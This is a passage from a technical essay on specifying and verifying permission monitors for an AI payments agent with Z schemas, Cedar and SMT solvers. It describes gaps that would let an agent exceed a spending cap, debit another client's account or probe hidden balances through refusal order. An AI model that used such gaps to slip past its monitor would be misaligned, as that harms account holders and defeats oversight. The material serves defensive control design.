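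In the blocking reading, an operation cannot happen outside its precondition. Object-Z, an object-oriented extension of Z, uses this reading, and most people would expect a permission to work this way. But the schema looks identical under both readings, so a programmer cannot tell from the text of Transfer which one its author intended.

### What an implementer may change

The difference matters most when someone turns the specification into a program. Refinement is the relation that should hold between the two: anyone content with the specification should also be content with the program. Let A be the operation as the author specified it and C the operation as the programmer built it, both over the same state. These are the conditions:

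| Condition | Contract reading | Blocking reading |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability: C works wherever A does | pre A ⇒ pre C | pre A ⇒ pre C |
| Correctness: what C does, A permits | pre A ∧ C ⇒ A | C ⇒ A |

The only difference is *pre A* in the lower row. The contract reading requires the program's results to agree with the specification only for calls inside the original precondition, while the blocking reading requires this for every call. Under the blocking reading, any result C gives must therefore satisfy A, so C cannot accept a call that A excludes. Together with applicability, this makes the two preconditions equal, which is how Smith and Derrick write the rule. A program that stores its data differently, such as in a list of past transfers instead of *spent*, also needs a relation linking its states to those of the specification.

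If a programmer deletes the line *owner(from?) = client*, the new operation still accepts every call that Transfer accepts and gives the same results for those calls. Both contract conditions hold, so deleting the only permission rule the author wrote out counts as a correct refinement, even though Mira's agent can now draw on every account in the bank. Under the blocking conditions, the change is not a correct refinement, because the new operation allows a debit from Tom's shop and Transfer does not.

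The cap can go the same way, even though it is an invariant. Imagine a counter that sticks at its limit:

```
spent′ = min {spent + amount?, 5000}
```

For calls within the cap, this line gives the same value as the original. For calls that would exceed it, the line records 5,000, but the money is still sent. If the agent has spent 4,000 and sends another 2,000, the counter shows 5,000, and the agent can continue until the account is empty. The invariant *spent ≤ 5000* remains true throughout. This version also satisfies the contract conditions, but it fails the blocking conditions.

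A refinement checker may not help. *Building a refinement checker for Z* (2011) adopts the contract conditions as the standard approach, and a checker that applied them to these two versions would accept both. *Results on Formal Stepwise Design in Z* (Deutsch, Henson and Reeves, 2002) compares six theories of refinement and proves that they form two groups of three equivalent theories. Preconditions are minimal in one group, so a designer may weaken them, and fixed in the other. Theories in the same group accept the same programs, so switching to another textbook's definition of contract refinement wouldn't help either. Whoever writes the permissions has to choose between the two groups.

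### How the related notations settled it

Z users have discussed the alternative for decades. Fixed preconditions are also called "firing conditions", a term used since at least Strulo's *How Firing Conditions Help Inheritance* (1995), a paper for the ninth conference of Z users. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) lists both readings as settings for refinement in Z, under the names "contractual" and "behavioural".

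*Guards, Preconditions, and Refinement in Z* (Miarka, Boiten and Derrick, 2000) gives each operation both a guard and a precondition. An operation cannot happen outside its guard. A third truth value covers calls for which the guard holds but the precondition may not hold, where the specifier doesn't care about the effect. One specification can therefore distinguish a forbidden call from one left undefined. For a tool that moves money, though, it is hard to think of a call that should be left undefined, since an arbitrary effect could include emptying the account.

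Event-B, a later notation of Abrial's, requires authors to write out their guards and, as Boiten (2011) explains in *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement*, to prove that each guard is at least as strong as the calculated precondition. An author who had given Transfer only the ownership guard would be unable to complete that proof, and would discover the three missing conditions. Z doesn't require this step, but an author can still write the conditions out. Boiten does so in a Z specification of a priority queue, an example from the computer scientist Carroll Morgan. The schema for removing an element includes the condition that the queue is not empty, because Event-B would need it as a guard. Adding the three calculated lines to Transfer would not change its meaning, but would save reviewers from deriving them. Under the contract reading, an implementer could still ignore all four conditions.

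Event-B also differs over whether a program may refuse calls that the specification allows. Boiten reports that Abrial considered forbidding this but found the condition "sometimes too strong". Smith and Winter had the same problem in *Incremental Development of Multi-Agent Systems in Object-Z* (2012), where they modelled software agents that move around a grid and accept tasks. Their first specification let an agent take charge of a shared task whenever it came across one. They then wanted to add a decision procedure so that the agent would take charge only if the expected reward was at least as good as that of continuing its own task. Standard refinement in Z and Object-Z does not allow this, because any action possible in the first version must remain possible in the next. They therefore adapted a more permissive relation, action refinement, which lets a designer restrict actions as long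 as this does not cause the whole system to get stuck.

| Refinement relation | May the program allow more calls? | May it allow fewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract refinement, usual in Z | Yes | No |
| Blocking refinement, with the conditions above | No | No |
| Event-B refinement | No | Yes, with an optional condition against getting stuck |
| Action refinement, as Smith and Winter adapt it | No | Yes, unless the system gets stuck |
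| Trace refinement, which requires only C ⇒ A | No | Yes, even all of them |

For permissions, the column about allowing more calls matters most, because a wrongly executed payment may be irreversible, while a wrongly refused one annoys the client. Contract refinement, the default in Z, is the only relation in the table that lets the implementer allow more calls than the specification does. Trace refinement is enough for safety, but a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it. Boiten and Derrick observe in *Understanding, explaining, and deriving refinement* that under any such relation, "doing nothing is always safe". A bank that relied on trace refinement would need a separate requirement that the agent can still make ordinary payments.

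A bank that asks for blocking refinement should also name the exact conditions. Smith and Winter note that Object-Z has a second set of rules, called upward or backward simulation, which does let a designer weaken a guard.

### Declaring the reading or writing the refusals

The shorter fix is to keep the schemas as they are and put one sentence at the front of the specification: "No operation can occur outside its precondition, and every implementation must satisfy the blocking conditions." Smith and Derrick give the example of a network node that accepts only messages addressed to it. Under the blocking reading, the node ignores other messages without an extra case in the specification, whereas under the contract reading, its behaviour when one arrives is undefined until the specifier adds a case in which nothing changes.

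But without extra text, the blocking reading can express only one exceptional behaviour, which is that nothing happens. An agent whose call fails needs an answer, preferably with a reason the model can use. A sentence on the front page is also easy to lose when somebody copies a schema into another document or loads it into a tool built for standard Z.

The more robust repair is to make the operation total, so that it has a specified result for every valid state and every input of the declared kind. The author adds refusals to cover every case outside *pre Transfer*. The precondition of the whole tool is then *true*. When *pre A* is true, the contract condition *pre A ∧ C ⇒ A* becomes *C ⇒ A*, so the two readings impose the same conditions and the programmer can assume either.

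This works only if the refusals are complete. The obvious refusal for a bank is insufficient funds, which the bank schemas in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* include:

```
┌─ InsufficientFunds ───────────────
│ ΞBank
│ from? : ACCOUNT
│ amount? : ℕ
│ result! : REPORT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ amount? > balance(from?)
│ result! = insufficientFunds
└───────────────────────────────────
```

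Suppose the payments author stopped there. Mira's current account holds 8,000, Tom's shop account holds 10,000, and the agent has spent 4,000:

| Call | Transfer | InsufficientFunds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from current to shop | Applies | Does not apply |
| 9,000 from current to shop | Does not apply | Applies |
| 2,000 from current to shop | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 500 from shop to current | Does not apply | Does not apply |
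| 500 from current to current | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Neither schema applies to the last three calls, so under the contract reading the tool may do anything. One call exceeds the cap and another takes money from Tom. In both cases the account holds enough to cover the payment, so a programmer who implements exactly the refusal in the specification will allow both calls.

Each part of the precondition therefore needs its own refusal. NotOwner from the previous section covers ownership, and two new schemas cover the cap and the self-transfer. Each has the same form as InsufficientFunds, with ΞBank at the top and its own report:

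| Schema | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Transfer ∧ Success | All four conditions of *pre Transfer* hold |
| NotOwner | *owner(from?) ≠ client* |
| InsufficientFunds | *owner(from?) = client* and *amount? > balance(from?)* |
| OverCap | *owner(from?) = client* and *spent + amount? > 5000* |
| SameAccount | *owner(from?) = client*, *from? = to?* and *amount? > 0* |
| All five joined by "or" | Always |

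The bottom row uses a rule, explained in the next section, that the precondition of schemas joined by "or" is the "or" of their preconditions. Woodcock and Davies recommend tables of this kind. Their table for a file system covers eight operations and gives each one's successful case, its errors and a final line that reads *true*. If that line read anything else, the specification would leave some cases of the operation uncovered.

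The table adds an ownership condition to InsufficientFunds to close a leak. In the first version, a request to take 12,000 from Tom's account satisfies both NotOwner and InsufficientFunds, so the programmer may return either report. If the program tests the funds first, the agent learns whether Tom's balance is below 12,000. It could find any balance below 16,384 in 14 refused calls by halving the range each time, without using the balance tool. With the added condition, every call on Tom's account returns the same report. A call for 9,000 from Mira's own account can still return either *insufficientFunds* or *overCap*, but both reports are true and concern her own money.

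A single refusal with the condition *¬ pre Transfer* is a shorter way to make the tool total. It stays complete when the state schema changes, because Z derives *pre* from the current definitions. But it gives the same report for every cause, so the report doesn't indicate whether the model should try a smaller amount or another account.

The completed tool does not allow refusals for reasons unrelated to the client. If the bank's ledger is offline, the monitor cannot check a balance, yet the specification still requires it to carry out every permitted transfer. The author can add a schema *Unavailable* with ΞBank, the report *unavailable* and no precondition. This schema applies to every call, so the monitor may always refuse instead of making a transfer. The programmer then has the freedom that trace refinement gives, so the monitor may even refuse every call, but it may never make a forbidden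 transfer.

Even a total operation covers only valid states and inputs of the declared kinds, so the monitor still has to reject negative amounts first. If the bank lowers the cap to 3,000 while Mira's session total is 4,000, the current state becomes invalid because it breaks the new invariant. ΞBank requires a valid state before and after, so even the refusals have no permitted result, and under the contract reading the tool may again do anything. The bank could apply the new cap only to new sessions, or the author could move the cap from the invariant into Transfer as an explicit condition, *spent + amount? ≤ cap*, and change OverCap to match.

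## Combining schemas into a whole policy

The transfer tool now consists of five schemas joined by "or". This "or" belongs to the schema calculus, the part of Z that builds new schemas from existing ones. A fraud team can write a rule about approvals in one schema, a finance team can write a rule about fees in another, and the bank can use the calculus to combine them into one policy. The sign ≙ means "is defined as".

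| Expression | Operator | Effect on a permission |
|---|---|---|
| S ∧ T | Conjunction | A call has to satisfy both schemas |
| S ∨ T | Disjunction | A call has to satisfy at least one |
| ¬S | Negation | Covers everything outside S, including values outside its declared ranges |
| S \ (x) | Hiding | Some value of x has to satisfy S, and x disappears from view |
| S ⨾ T | Sequential composition | S happens, then T starts from the state that S left |
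| ∃ ΔLocal • S ∧ Promote | Promotion | Applies S to one entry in a table |

### Adding a restriction

Conjunction merges the declarations of two schemas and requires both predicates. A variable that appears in both must have the same type in each. Suppose the bank builds a confirmation screen that the model doesn't control, and wants the client to approve each payment above 2,500. An approval should work only once. The approvals need a state schema of their own:

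```
┌─ Approvals ───────────────────────────────────────
│ approved : ℙ (ACCOUNT × ACCOUNT × ℕ)
└───────────────────────────────────────────────────

┌─ NeedsApproval ───────────────────────────────────
│ ΔApprovals
│ from?, to? : ACCOUNT
│ amount? : ℕ
├───────────────────────────────────────────────────
│ amount? > 2500 ⇒ (from?, to?, amount?) ∈ approved
│ approved′ = approved ∖ {(from?, to?, amount?)}
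└───────────────────────────────────────────────────

ApprovedTransfer ≙ Transfer ∧ NeedsApproval
```

Each member of *approved* is a triple of a source, a destination and an amount. If Mira approves 3,000 from her current account to the shop, the agent cannot use that approval for 3,100 or for another payee. Sankar and colleagues use a stricter rule in LeanGuard, which ties each confirmation to the exact action and arguments, the version of the data and the details the customer saw. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, of which 338 were writes without the customer's confirmation.

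The last line of NeedsApproval removes the approval from the set once it is used. Within one session this makes no difference, because two payments above 2,500 would exceed the cap of 5,000 anyway. But *spent* starts again from 0 the next day, so if approvals outlast the session, an approval left in the set would let the agent repeat the payment.

The author should add this restriction to Transfer, not to the finished tool. Suppose Mira's current account holds 8,000 and the agent requests 9,000 without approval. InsufficientFunds covers this call, but if NeedsApproval applied to the whole tool, the refusal would have to satisfy it too and couldn't, so the call would have no permitted result. The author should write another refusal, NotApproved, and join it to the rest with "or".

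The older refusals also need ΞApprovals, because ΞBank doesn't include the new set. Without ΞApprovals, a refused request to take 1 from Tom's account could add an approval for a payment of 5,000.

### Adding a permitted case

Suppose Mira wants the agent to move money between her own accounts without counting it toward the cap. The author copies Transfer into a schema called MoveOwn, adds the line *owner(to?) = client* and changes the line for the running total to *spent′ = spent*. The disjunction Transfer ∨ MoveOwn then describes both ways the tool can succeed.

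If Mira has spent 4,900, moving 500 from her current account to her savings satisfies only MoveOwn. The same call satisfies both MoveOwn and Transfer if she has spent 1,000, so the bank may or may not count the 500 as spending. Adding *owner(to?) ≠ client* to Transfer would remove this ambiguity.

Preconditions are easy to calculate here. An after-state satisfies "S or T" exactly when it satisfies one of them, so:

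```
pre (S ∨ T)  ⇔  pre S ∨ pre T
```

The position of the brackets matters once a policy contains both "and" and "or":

```
(Transfer ∧ NeedsApproval) ∨ (MoveOwn ∧ ΞApprovals)
(Transfer ∨ MoveOwn) ∧ NeedsApproval
```

The upper version lets the agent move 4,000 between Mira's accounts without asking her, and the lower one doesn't. The bank could want either. But a team that adds a case with "or" can cancel another team's restriction for every call in that case, without editing the restriction.

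### When two schemas fix the same variable

The finance team decides that the bank's 1% fee should count toward the cap. It writes a schema in which *div* divides and rounds down:

```
┌─ CountFee ─────────────────────────────────
│ ΔBank
│ amount? : ℕ
├────────────────────────────────────────────
│ spent′ = spent + amount? + amount? div 100
└────────────────────────────────────────────
```

The bank then defines the successful case as Transfer ∧ CountFee. Take a payment of 1,000 at the start of a session, with enough money in the account:

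| Schema | Required value of *spent′* | Does its precondition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1,000 | Yes |
| CountFee | 1,010 | Yes |
| Transfer ∧ CountFee | Both 1,000 and 1,010 | No |

Each schema permits an after-state, but no after-state satisfies both. The combined tool can run only when the fee is 0, which means for payments below 100. So *pre (S ∧ T)* can be stricter than *pre S ∧ pre T*. A reviewer who calculates the two preconditions separately will miss the contradiction, and the type checker won't report it. Under the blocking reading, the agent can't make most of its payments. Under the contract reading, the combined schema places no limit on what the tool does with a payment of 100 or more.

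Using the looser line *spent′ ≥ spent + amount?* in Transfer would solve this, because the conjunction would then give 1,010. The other fix is to let only one schema determine each after-value. Preconditions combine safely when the schemas constrain separate after-variables, as Transfer and NeedsApproval do, or when one schema only adds conditions on the before-state and inputs.

The looser line can still lead to the contradiction later. A programmer who implements that schema separately may choose *spent′ = spent + amount?*, which correctly refines it under both readings but brings the contradiction back. An operator is monotonic if refining one part always refines the whole. Building a program schema by schema depends on this property. *Operation Refinement and Monotonicity in the Schema Calculus* (Deutsch, Henson and Reeves, 2003) analyses it for four schema operations under three notions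 of refinement.

Disjunction has a similar problem under the contract reading. The counter from the previous section that sticks at 5,000 is a correct contract refinement of Transfer alone. But joining it to OverCap with "or" allows a payment above the cap, which the original tool could only refuse. Completing the tool with refusals therefore protects the bank only if the programmer must refine the tool as a whole rather than each schema separately.

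### What "not Transfer" includes

An author who wants to refuse everything Transfer does not permit might write ¬Transfer. Negating a schema in Z first moves the ranges from its declarations into its predicate, then negates the whole predicate. The declaration *amount? : ℕ* adds the condition *amount? ≥ 0* to that predicate, so a negative amount also satisfies ¬Transfer.

Suppose the specification defines the refusal as ¬Transfer together with the report *rejected*. A call with the amount −200 satisfies ¬Transfer whatever the after-state is, so the tool may report a rejection and still change the balances in any way. Even for a permitted transfer of 200 to the shop, where Transfer allows exactly one after-state, ¬Transfer allows all the others, including one in which Mira's account is empty.

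Adding ΞBank would keep the balances fixed, but the tool could still refuse the valid transfer of 200, because "nothing changed" is not the result that Transfer describes. The single refusal from the previous section avoids both problems, because it negates the precondition inside a schema that declares the ranges again:

```
┌─ Refuse ──────────────────────────
│ ΞBank
│ from?, to? : ACCOUNT
│ amount? : ℕ
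│ result! : REPORT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ ¬ pre Transfer
│ result! = rejected
└───────────────────────────────────
```

This covers exactly the calls with declared inputs that Transfer cannot carry out.

### Hiding a variable and joining two calls

Hiding x in a schema puts "there is some x such that" in front of the predicate and removes x from the declarations. For example, hiding an operation's after-state and outputs gives its precondition.

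Hiding the inputs as well shows whether any call to a tool could still be allowed. If Mira's total has reached 5,000 and *amount?* must be at least 1, then *pre Transfer \ (from?, to?, amount?)* is false, because no arguments would work. The host program could then leave the transfer tool off the list it gives the model. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, which passes agents' tool calls to the tools, has a similar feature. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway works out which actions the current policies would always deny and omits them when an agent asks for the list of tools.

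Hiding is the wrong way to check an actual call because it makes the check too permissive. With *from?* hidden, the condition holds whenever some account could fund the payment. A call that draws on Tom's account would pass even if only Mira's account could fund the payment.

Sequential composition makes the after-state of one operation the before-state of the next. It renames both states to the same double-primed variables, requires both predicates to hold, and hides those variables. Inputs with the same name merge, so an author who wants two different payments has to rename the inputs of one of them. Suppose the agent uses Transfer to move 200 from Mira's current account to her savings and then moves it back. In the composition, every balance returns to its old value but *spent* rises by 400, so the agent can exhaust the cap without paying anyone.

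The precondition of a composition is optimistic too. Suppose the bank may add a fee of 0 to 50 to *spent* on each transfer, and the agent plans to pay a shop in two instalments of 2,500, starting with *spent* at 0. The precondition of the pair holds because the second instalment can go ahead from one possible middle state, where *spent* is exactly 2,500. If the bank charges a fee of 2 on the first instalment, *spent* becomes 2,502 and the second instalment would break the cap, so the agent cannot pay the shop the other half.

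To guarantee that both calls can go ahead, the monitor has to check that the second call is allowed in *every* state the bank may produce after the first. This limits the other instalment to 2,450, or 2,400 if the monitor also leaves room for that instalment's fee.

### A separate cap for each client

So far *client* has been a constant, because the specification covers one session. A monitor for the whole bank needs a running total for each client. Promotion gets there without rewriting the rule for one total. In the code below, the square brackets are a one-line way to write a schema, with declarations before the bar and the predicate after it:

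```
Session  ≙ [spent : ℕ | spent ≤ 5000]
Spend    ≙ [ΔSession; amount? : ℕ | spent′ = spent + amount?]
Sessions ≙ [session : CLIENT ⇸ Session]

┌─ ForCaller ────────────────────────────────
│ ΔSessions
│ ΔSession
│ caller? : CLIENT
├────────────────────────────────────────────
│ caller? ∈ dom session
│ θSession = session(caller?)
│ session′ = session ⊕ {caller? ↦ θSession′}
└────────────────────────────────────────────

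ClientSpend ≙ ∃ ΔSession • Spend ∧ ForCaller
```

θSession ("theta Session") is a record of the current values in Session, which here means just *spent*. ForCaller finds the caller's record in the table, and puts the changed record back without touching anyone else's. Spend describes the change itself. The quantifier then hides the single record, which leaves an operation on the table.

If Mira has spent 4,000 and Tom 1,000, a payment of 2,000 is within Tom's cap but not Mira's. After Tom's payment, his entry is 3,000 and Mira's is still 4,000. The balances and owners stay outside the table because all clients share them. The full tool joins ClientSpend to a version of Transfer that omits *spent* and requires *owner(from?) = caller?*.

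The variable *caller?* looks like any other input, but the monitor has to take it from the login, as it did with *client*.

Session's invariant is the only limit on the new record, so Z authors call this a free promotion. The precondition of the promoted operation is the caller's own condition plus the requirement that the caller is in the table. A limit across the table makes the promotion constrained, and the author then has to calculate the precondition on the whole table. Suppose Mira and Tom work for a firm whose agents may spend 6,000 between them, and Mira has spent 3,000 and Tom 2,500. A further 1,000 would take Mira to 4,000, which is within her own cap, but it would take the firm to 6,500, which is over its limit.

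### Permits, requirements and forbids

Languages built for access rules avoid several of these errors by restricting what a rule can contain. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the AgentCore gateway evaluates Cedar policies on each tool call. Each policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits who may do what to which resource, and optional conditions. A bank could write these two, where the resource is the source account and *risk* is a score for the payee from a fraud-detection service:

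```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.risk > 7 };
```

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* sums up how policies combine as "default deny, forbid wins, no ordering". Cedar allows a request that satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result. The designers proved these properties, and *Cedar* (2024) describes their Lean model of the language.

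A Cedar policy cannot change any state, so two policies cannot require different values of *spent′*, but they can still conflict. In an example from AWS, one policy permits refunds below 100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below 500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid cancels the permit completely. This is probably unintended, but it causes refusals rather than unwanted refunds. Also for this reason, Cedar cannot keep the running total. The application has to update it and supply it with each request, unless the bank uses an extension of Cedar that records earlier calls.

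LeanGuard has permits and forbids too, and adds requirements, which are conditions that must hold whenever they apply. In the formula that Sankar and colleagues give, the monitor admits a call exactly when some permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds and the evaluation produces no errors. Without the error condition, the schema calculus expresses this directly:

```
Call  ≙ [Bank; Approvals; from?, to? : ACCOUNT; amount? : ℕ]

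Allow ≙ [Call | (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₖ) ∧ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₘ ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ]
```

P, R and F stand for permits, requirements and forbids, which are conditions on the before-state and the inputs only. Default deny follows from the "or", because an empty list of permits has no true member. The order doesn't matter because "and" and "or" give the same result in any order. Call declares the amount as a natural number, so negating a forbid cannot readmit −200. All the permits are inside one pair of brackets and the restrictions are outside, so a team that adds a permit cannot cancel another team's requirement the way MoveOwn cancelled the approval rule.

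Forbids are logically redundant here, since forbidding F is the same as requiring ¬F. Sankar and colleagues' policies for τ²-bench have 45 rules for 43 tools, and none of these rules is a forbid. Each policy has one permit for the tools in its domain, a rule about the form of the arguments, and requirements for everything else. Their policy template for DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, does include a forbid, for operations that no approval can authorize.

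### When data is missing

If the fraud-detection service has no score for a new payee, reading *context.risk* in the Cedar policy above causes an error. The authorizer then ignores the policy, according to Cedar's documentation, and *skip* is the only error-handling mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same behaviour. Ignoring a permit can only remove access, but ignoring a forbid can grant it, and here the permit still applies, so the agent is allowed to pay an account that has no risk score.

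LeanGuard refuses in this situation. It distinguishes an error from a false condition, so a rule that negates a condition cannot turn missing evidence into permission.

| Where the error occurs | Cedar | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| In the only permit | Refuses | Refuses |
| In one permit, while another holds | Allows, if no forbid holds | Refuses |
| In a requirement (in Cedar, a forbid with an exception) | Allows, if a permit holds and no other forbid does | Refuses |
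| In a forbid | Allows, if a permit holds and no other forbid does | Refuses |

A Cedar author can make a missing value lead to a refusal by testing for the value first. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, repairs a policy that forbids access unless a request comes through an administrators' network by checking that the request contains the network information before reading it. For the payments agent, the condition would become *!(context has risk) || context.risk > 7*. The blog also suggests that the application could override any "allow" that comes with an evaluation error, in case the author forgot to repair a forbid policy.

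The schema calculus has no equivalent of an evaluation error. If *risk* is a partial function and the payee isn't in it, *risk(to?) > 7* has no dependable truth value, and a programmer who treats it as false makes the forbid disappear. The author therefore has to add an undefined value explicitly. With RULE as a basic type and Call extended to include *risk*, the whole pattern becomes:

```
VERDICT ::= yes | no | error

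│ verdict : RULE × Call → VERDICT
│ permits, requirements, forbids : ℙ RULE

┌─ Allow ──────────────────────────────────────
│ Call
├──────────────────────────────────────────────
│ ∃ p : permits • verdict(p, θCall) = yes
│ ∀ p : permits • verdict(p, θCall) ≠ error
│ ∀ r : requirements • verdict(r, θCall) = yes
│ ∀ f : forbids • verdict(f, θCall) = no
└──────────────────────────────────────────────
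```

The three sets contain the rules that apply to the transfer tool. The author also has to define when each rule's verdict is *error*. For the risk rule, that is when *to? ∉ dom risk*. The lines for requirements and forbids then exclude errors without a separate condition, because *error* is neither *yes* nor *no*. Because of the line that rules out errors in permits, a permit whose verdict is *error* blocks a call that another permit would have allowed, as it does in LeanGuard. A bank could drop that line without letting missing data authorize a payment.

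Refusing on every error can block many calls, including acceptable ones. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and almost half of these were general shell commands. Sometimes the missing value wouldn't affect the decision. If the bank forbids only payments above 1,000 to risky accounts, a payment of 200 is acceptable whatever the score. The author can replace the missing score with "for every possible score", which allows the call only if no score would have forbidden it. This is the cautious counterpart of hiding. It refuses a payment of 2,000 to the unscored payee but allows the payment of 200.

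## Checking the specification before it is used

The payments policy now has more than a dozen schemas, and a missing line or a misplaced "or" in any of them can change what the agent may do. An author can look for such mistakes before any agent runs. Type checking takes the least effort, searching through a small version of the bank takes more, and proof takes the most. Solvers can also compare two versions of a policy, and companies now offer this kind of check for agents' permissions.

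### Type checking

The fuzz tool checks each schema and how the schemas fit together. If the fraud team declares *to?* as a client and the payments team declares it as an account, fuzz rejects the conjunction of their schemas. It also reports undeclared names, such as *spend′* written instead of *spent′*. But it accepts the contradictory combination of Transfer and CountFee, and it accepts a tool that lacks a refusal.

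Spivey notes in *FUZZ 2000* that fuzz accepts Z as defined in the second edition of the reference manual, and that there are no plans to support the ISO standard. A bank whose auditors insist on standard Z will need a different checker. The choice of checker also affects the next step, because ProZ, the tool described below, uses fuzz to read specifications.

### Searching a small bank

ProB lets an author step through a specification one operation at a time (animation) and searches the states that the operations can reach (model checking). ProZ is its extension for Z. According to its documentation, ProZ requires a schema called Init that includes exactly one other schema, which ProZ takes to be the state. ProZ treats a schema as an operation if it declares the before and after forms of every state variable and no other schema refers to it. The finished transfer tool meets this test, but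 Transfer doesn't, because the tool refers to it. If the author forgets to join OverCap to the tool, ProZ will therefore list OverCap as a separate operation, which is a useful warning.

The search has to be finite, so the author shrinks the bank to three accounts with 9 between them, a cap of 5 instead of 5,000, and amounts from 0 to 9. Transfers don't create money, so there are 55 ways to divide the 9 among the accounts. With six possible values of *spent*, this gives at most 330 states for a fixed client and fixed owners. Each state has 90 possible calls, 27 of which send a positive amount from an account to itself. A program can try all 29,700 combinations of state and call.

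The search can reveal a missing cap only if the cap is in the right place. While *spent ≤ 5* is part of Bank, a transfer that would break it has no after-state, so ProZ never reaches a state above the cap and has no violation to report. To test whether Transfer respects the cap by itself, the author moves the condition out of Bank and into a schema called Invariant, which ProZ checks in every state it explores:

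```
Init      ≙ [Bank′ | spent′ = 0 ∧ balance′ = opening ∧ owner′ = register]
Invariant ≙ [spent : ℕ | spent ≤ 5]
Scope     ≙ [spent : ℕ | spent ≤ 10]
```

The constants *opening* and *register* hold the small bank's balances and owners. If Transfer omits the line for the cap, the search can find a session that spends 4 and then 2. ProZ doesn't explore beyond a state that violates Scope. Without Scope, the agent could pass 1 back and forth between Mira's accounts forever, raising *spent* each time.

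A missing refusal doesn't break any invariant, so checking the invariants won't find it. To look for one, the author can write a schema, Gap, that includes ΞBank, declares the inputs of a transfer and negates the conditions of Transfer and of every refusal written so far. ProZ will treat Gap as an operation, and if Gap can ever happen, some call has no specified result. Without SameAccount, Gap could happen as soon as Mira had money to send and room under the cap.

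Shrinking the numbers can also hide mistakes. CountFee's conflict with Transfer begins at an amount of 100, so this search wouldn't reveal it unless the author scaled down the fee rule too.

### Proving a property for every bank

A proof has no such limit on size. The author doesn't need one to show that operations preserve the cap while the cap is in Bank, because every operation includes Bank′ and so permits no result above 5,000. The author only has to show that a valid initial state exists and calculate the preconditions. Proof is more useful for properties that the schemas don't state.

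One such property is that the total money in the bank never changes. Transfer subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another, and the refusals leave all balances unchanged. By induction, the total stays the same through any sequence of calls, for any finite number of accounts. But this proof would also work if Transfer had no ownership line, because taking money from someone else's account and moving it to another doesn't change the total either.

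A better property for permissions is that nobody except the client loses money:

```
∀ a : ACCOUNT • owner(a) ≠ client ⇒ balance′(a) ≥ balance(a)
```

The refusals satisfy this because they change nothing. In a successful transfer, the accounts not involved keep their balances, and the destination's balance can't fall because the amount is a natural number. The source's balance may fall, but the source belongs to the client. The step about the source fails if somebody deletes the ownership line, and the step about the destination fails if somebody declares the amount as an integer.

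This proof makes no assumption about how the language model chooses its calls. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the same approach to the software through which agents act. It models the AI as an oracle that may produce any action of the right type, and requires the surrounding layer to enforce the policy whatever the AI outputs. The guarantee covers only properties of the modelled actions, their arguments and the state. Similarly, a Z proof can't rule out a payment route that the specification omits.

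### Asking what a change would allow

Banks change policies after deployment, often because a monitor has blocked something an agent needed. A reviewer then wants to know whether the new policy allows anything the old one blocked. An SMT solver can help, because it searches for values that make a formula true and, for many kinds of formula, can prove that none exist.

Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces this kind of containment query for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. OpenShell checks an agent's outbound requests, and NVIDIA explains that it can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface. The query is:

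```
∃ request • new(request) ∧ ¬ old(request)
```

Suppose the payments agent may read anything under /accounts/ on the bank's server, and an administrator wants it to add notes to Mira's account as well. GET is the method for reading and POST is one for writing:

```
old:  method = GET                   and the path starts with /accounts/
new:  (method = GET or method = POST) and the path starts with /accounts/
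```

A request that satisfies *new* but not *old* has a path under /accounts/ and doesn't use GET, so it must use POST. The solver might return a POST to /accounts/ACC2002/transfers. The administrator meant to allow notes but has also allowed transfers, including from other people's accounts. The administrator can fix this by permitting POST only for /accounts/ACC1001/notes. If the reviewer then checks whether the new policy allows anything besides the old requests and a POST to that path, the solver will find nothing.

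The same query works on preconditions in Z. MoveOwn, which lets Mira move money between her own accounts without using up the cap, adds these calls to the tool:

```
∃ Bank; from?, to? : ACCOUNT; amount? : ℕ •
    (pre Transfer ∨ pre MoveOwn) ∧ ¬ pre Transfer
```

MoveOwn has the same conditions as Transfer, except that the destination must also belong to the client and the cap doesn't apply. Every answer is therefore, as the bank intended, a move between Mira's accounts that would have exceeded the cap, such as moving 1 when *spent* is already 5,000.

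However, the query doesn't reveal everything that MoveOwn changes. Both versions allow a move of 500 to Mira's savings that fits under the cap, so the solver doesn't return it. But MoveOwn leaves the total unchanged, so the agent can later pay other people 500 more than the old version would allow. To find this difference, the reviewer has to compare results as well as preconditions, by asking the solver for a combination of before-state, call and after-state that the new tool permits and the old one doesn't. If no such combination exists, the condition C ⇒ A for trace refinement holds.

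Solvers can handle these conditions, which consist of simple arithmetic and table lookups, but no program can decide every Z predicate. Restricting the language avoids this problem. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable policy comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar. *SymCert* describes how to translate Cedar policies into solver formulas and turn each counterexample back into a concrete request. Developers can also prove that an analysis built on this translation is sound and complete. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces similar checks for CEL, another language for policy conditions. One of them tests whether a policy rewritten by an AI matches the original, which amounts to a containment query in each direction.

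Amazon now combines several of these checks in Greenlight, a service in preview. In *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a language model drafts the policies from materials such as business procedures and logs of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would block.

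The payments policy could use both kinds of check. A conflict query would search for a payment that Transfer and CountFee each accept separately but not together. Replaying recorded calls would show how many ordinary payments the combined rule stops. But if no agent has yet tried a forbidden call, a replay can't reveal that the policy would allow it.

### When a language model drafts the schemas

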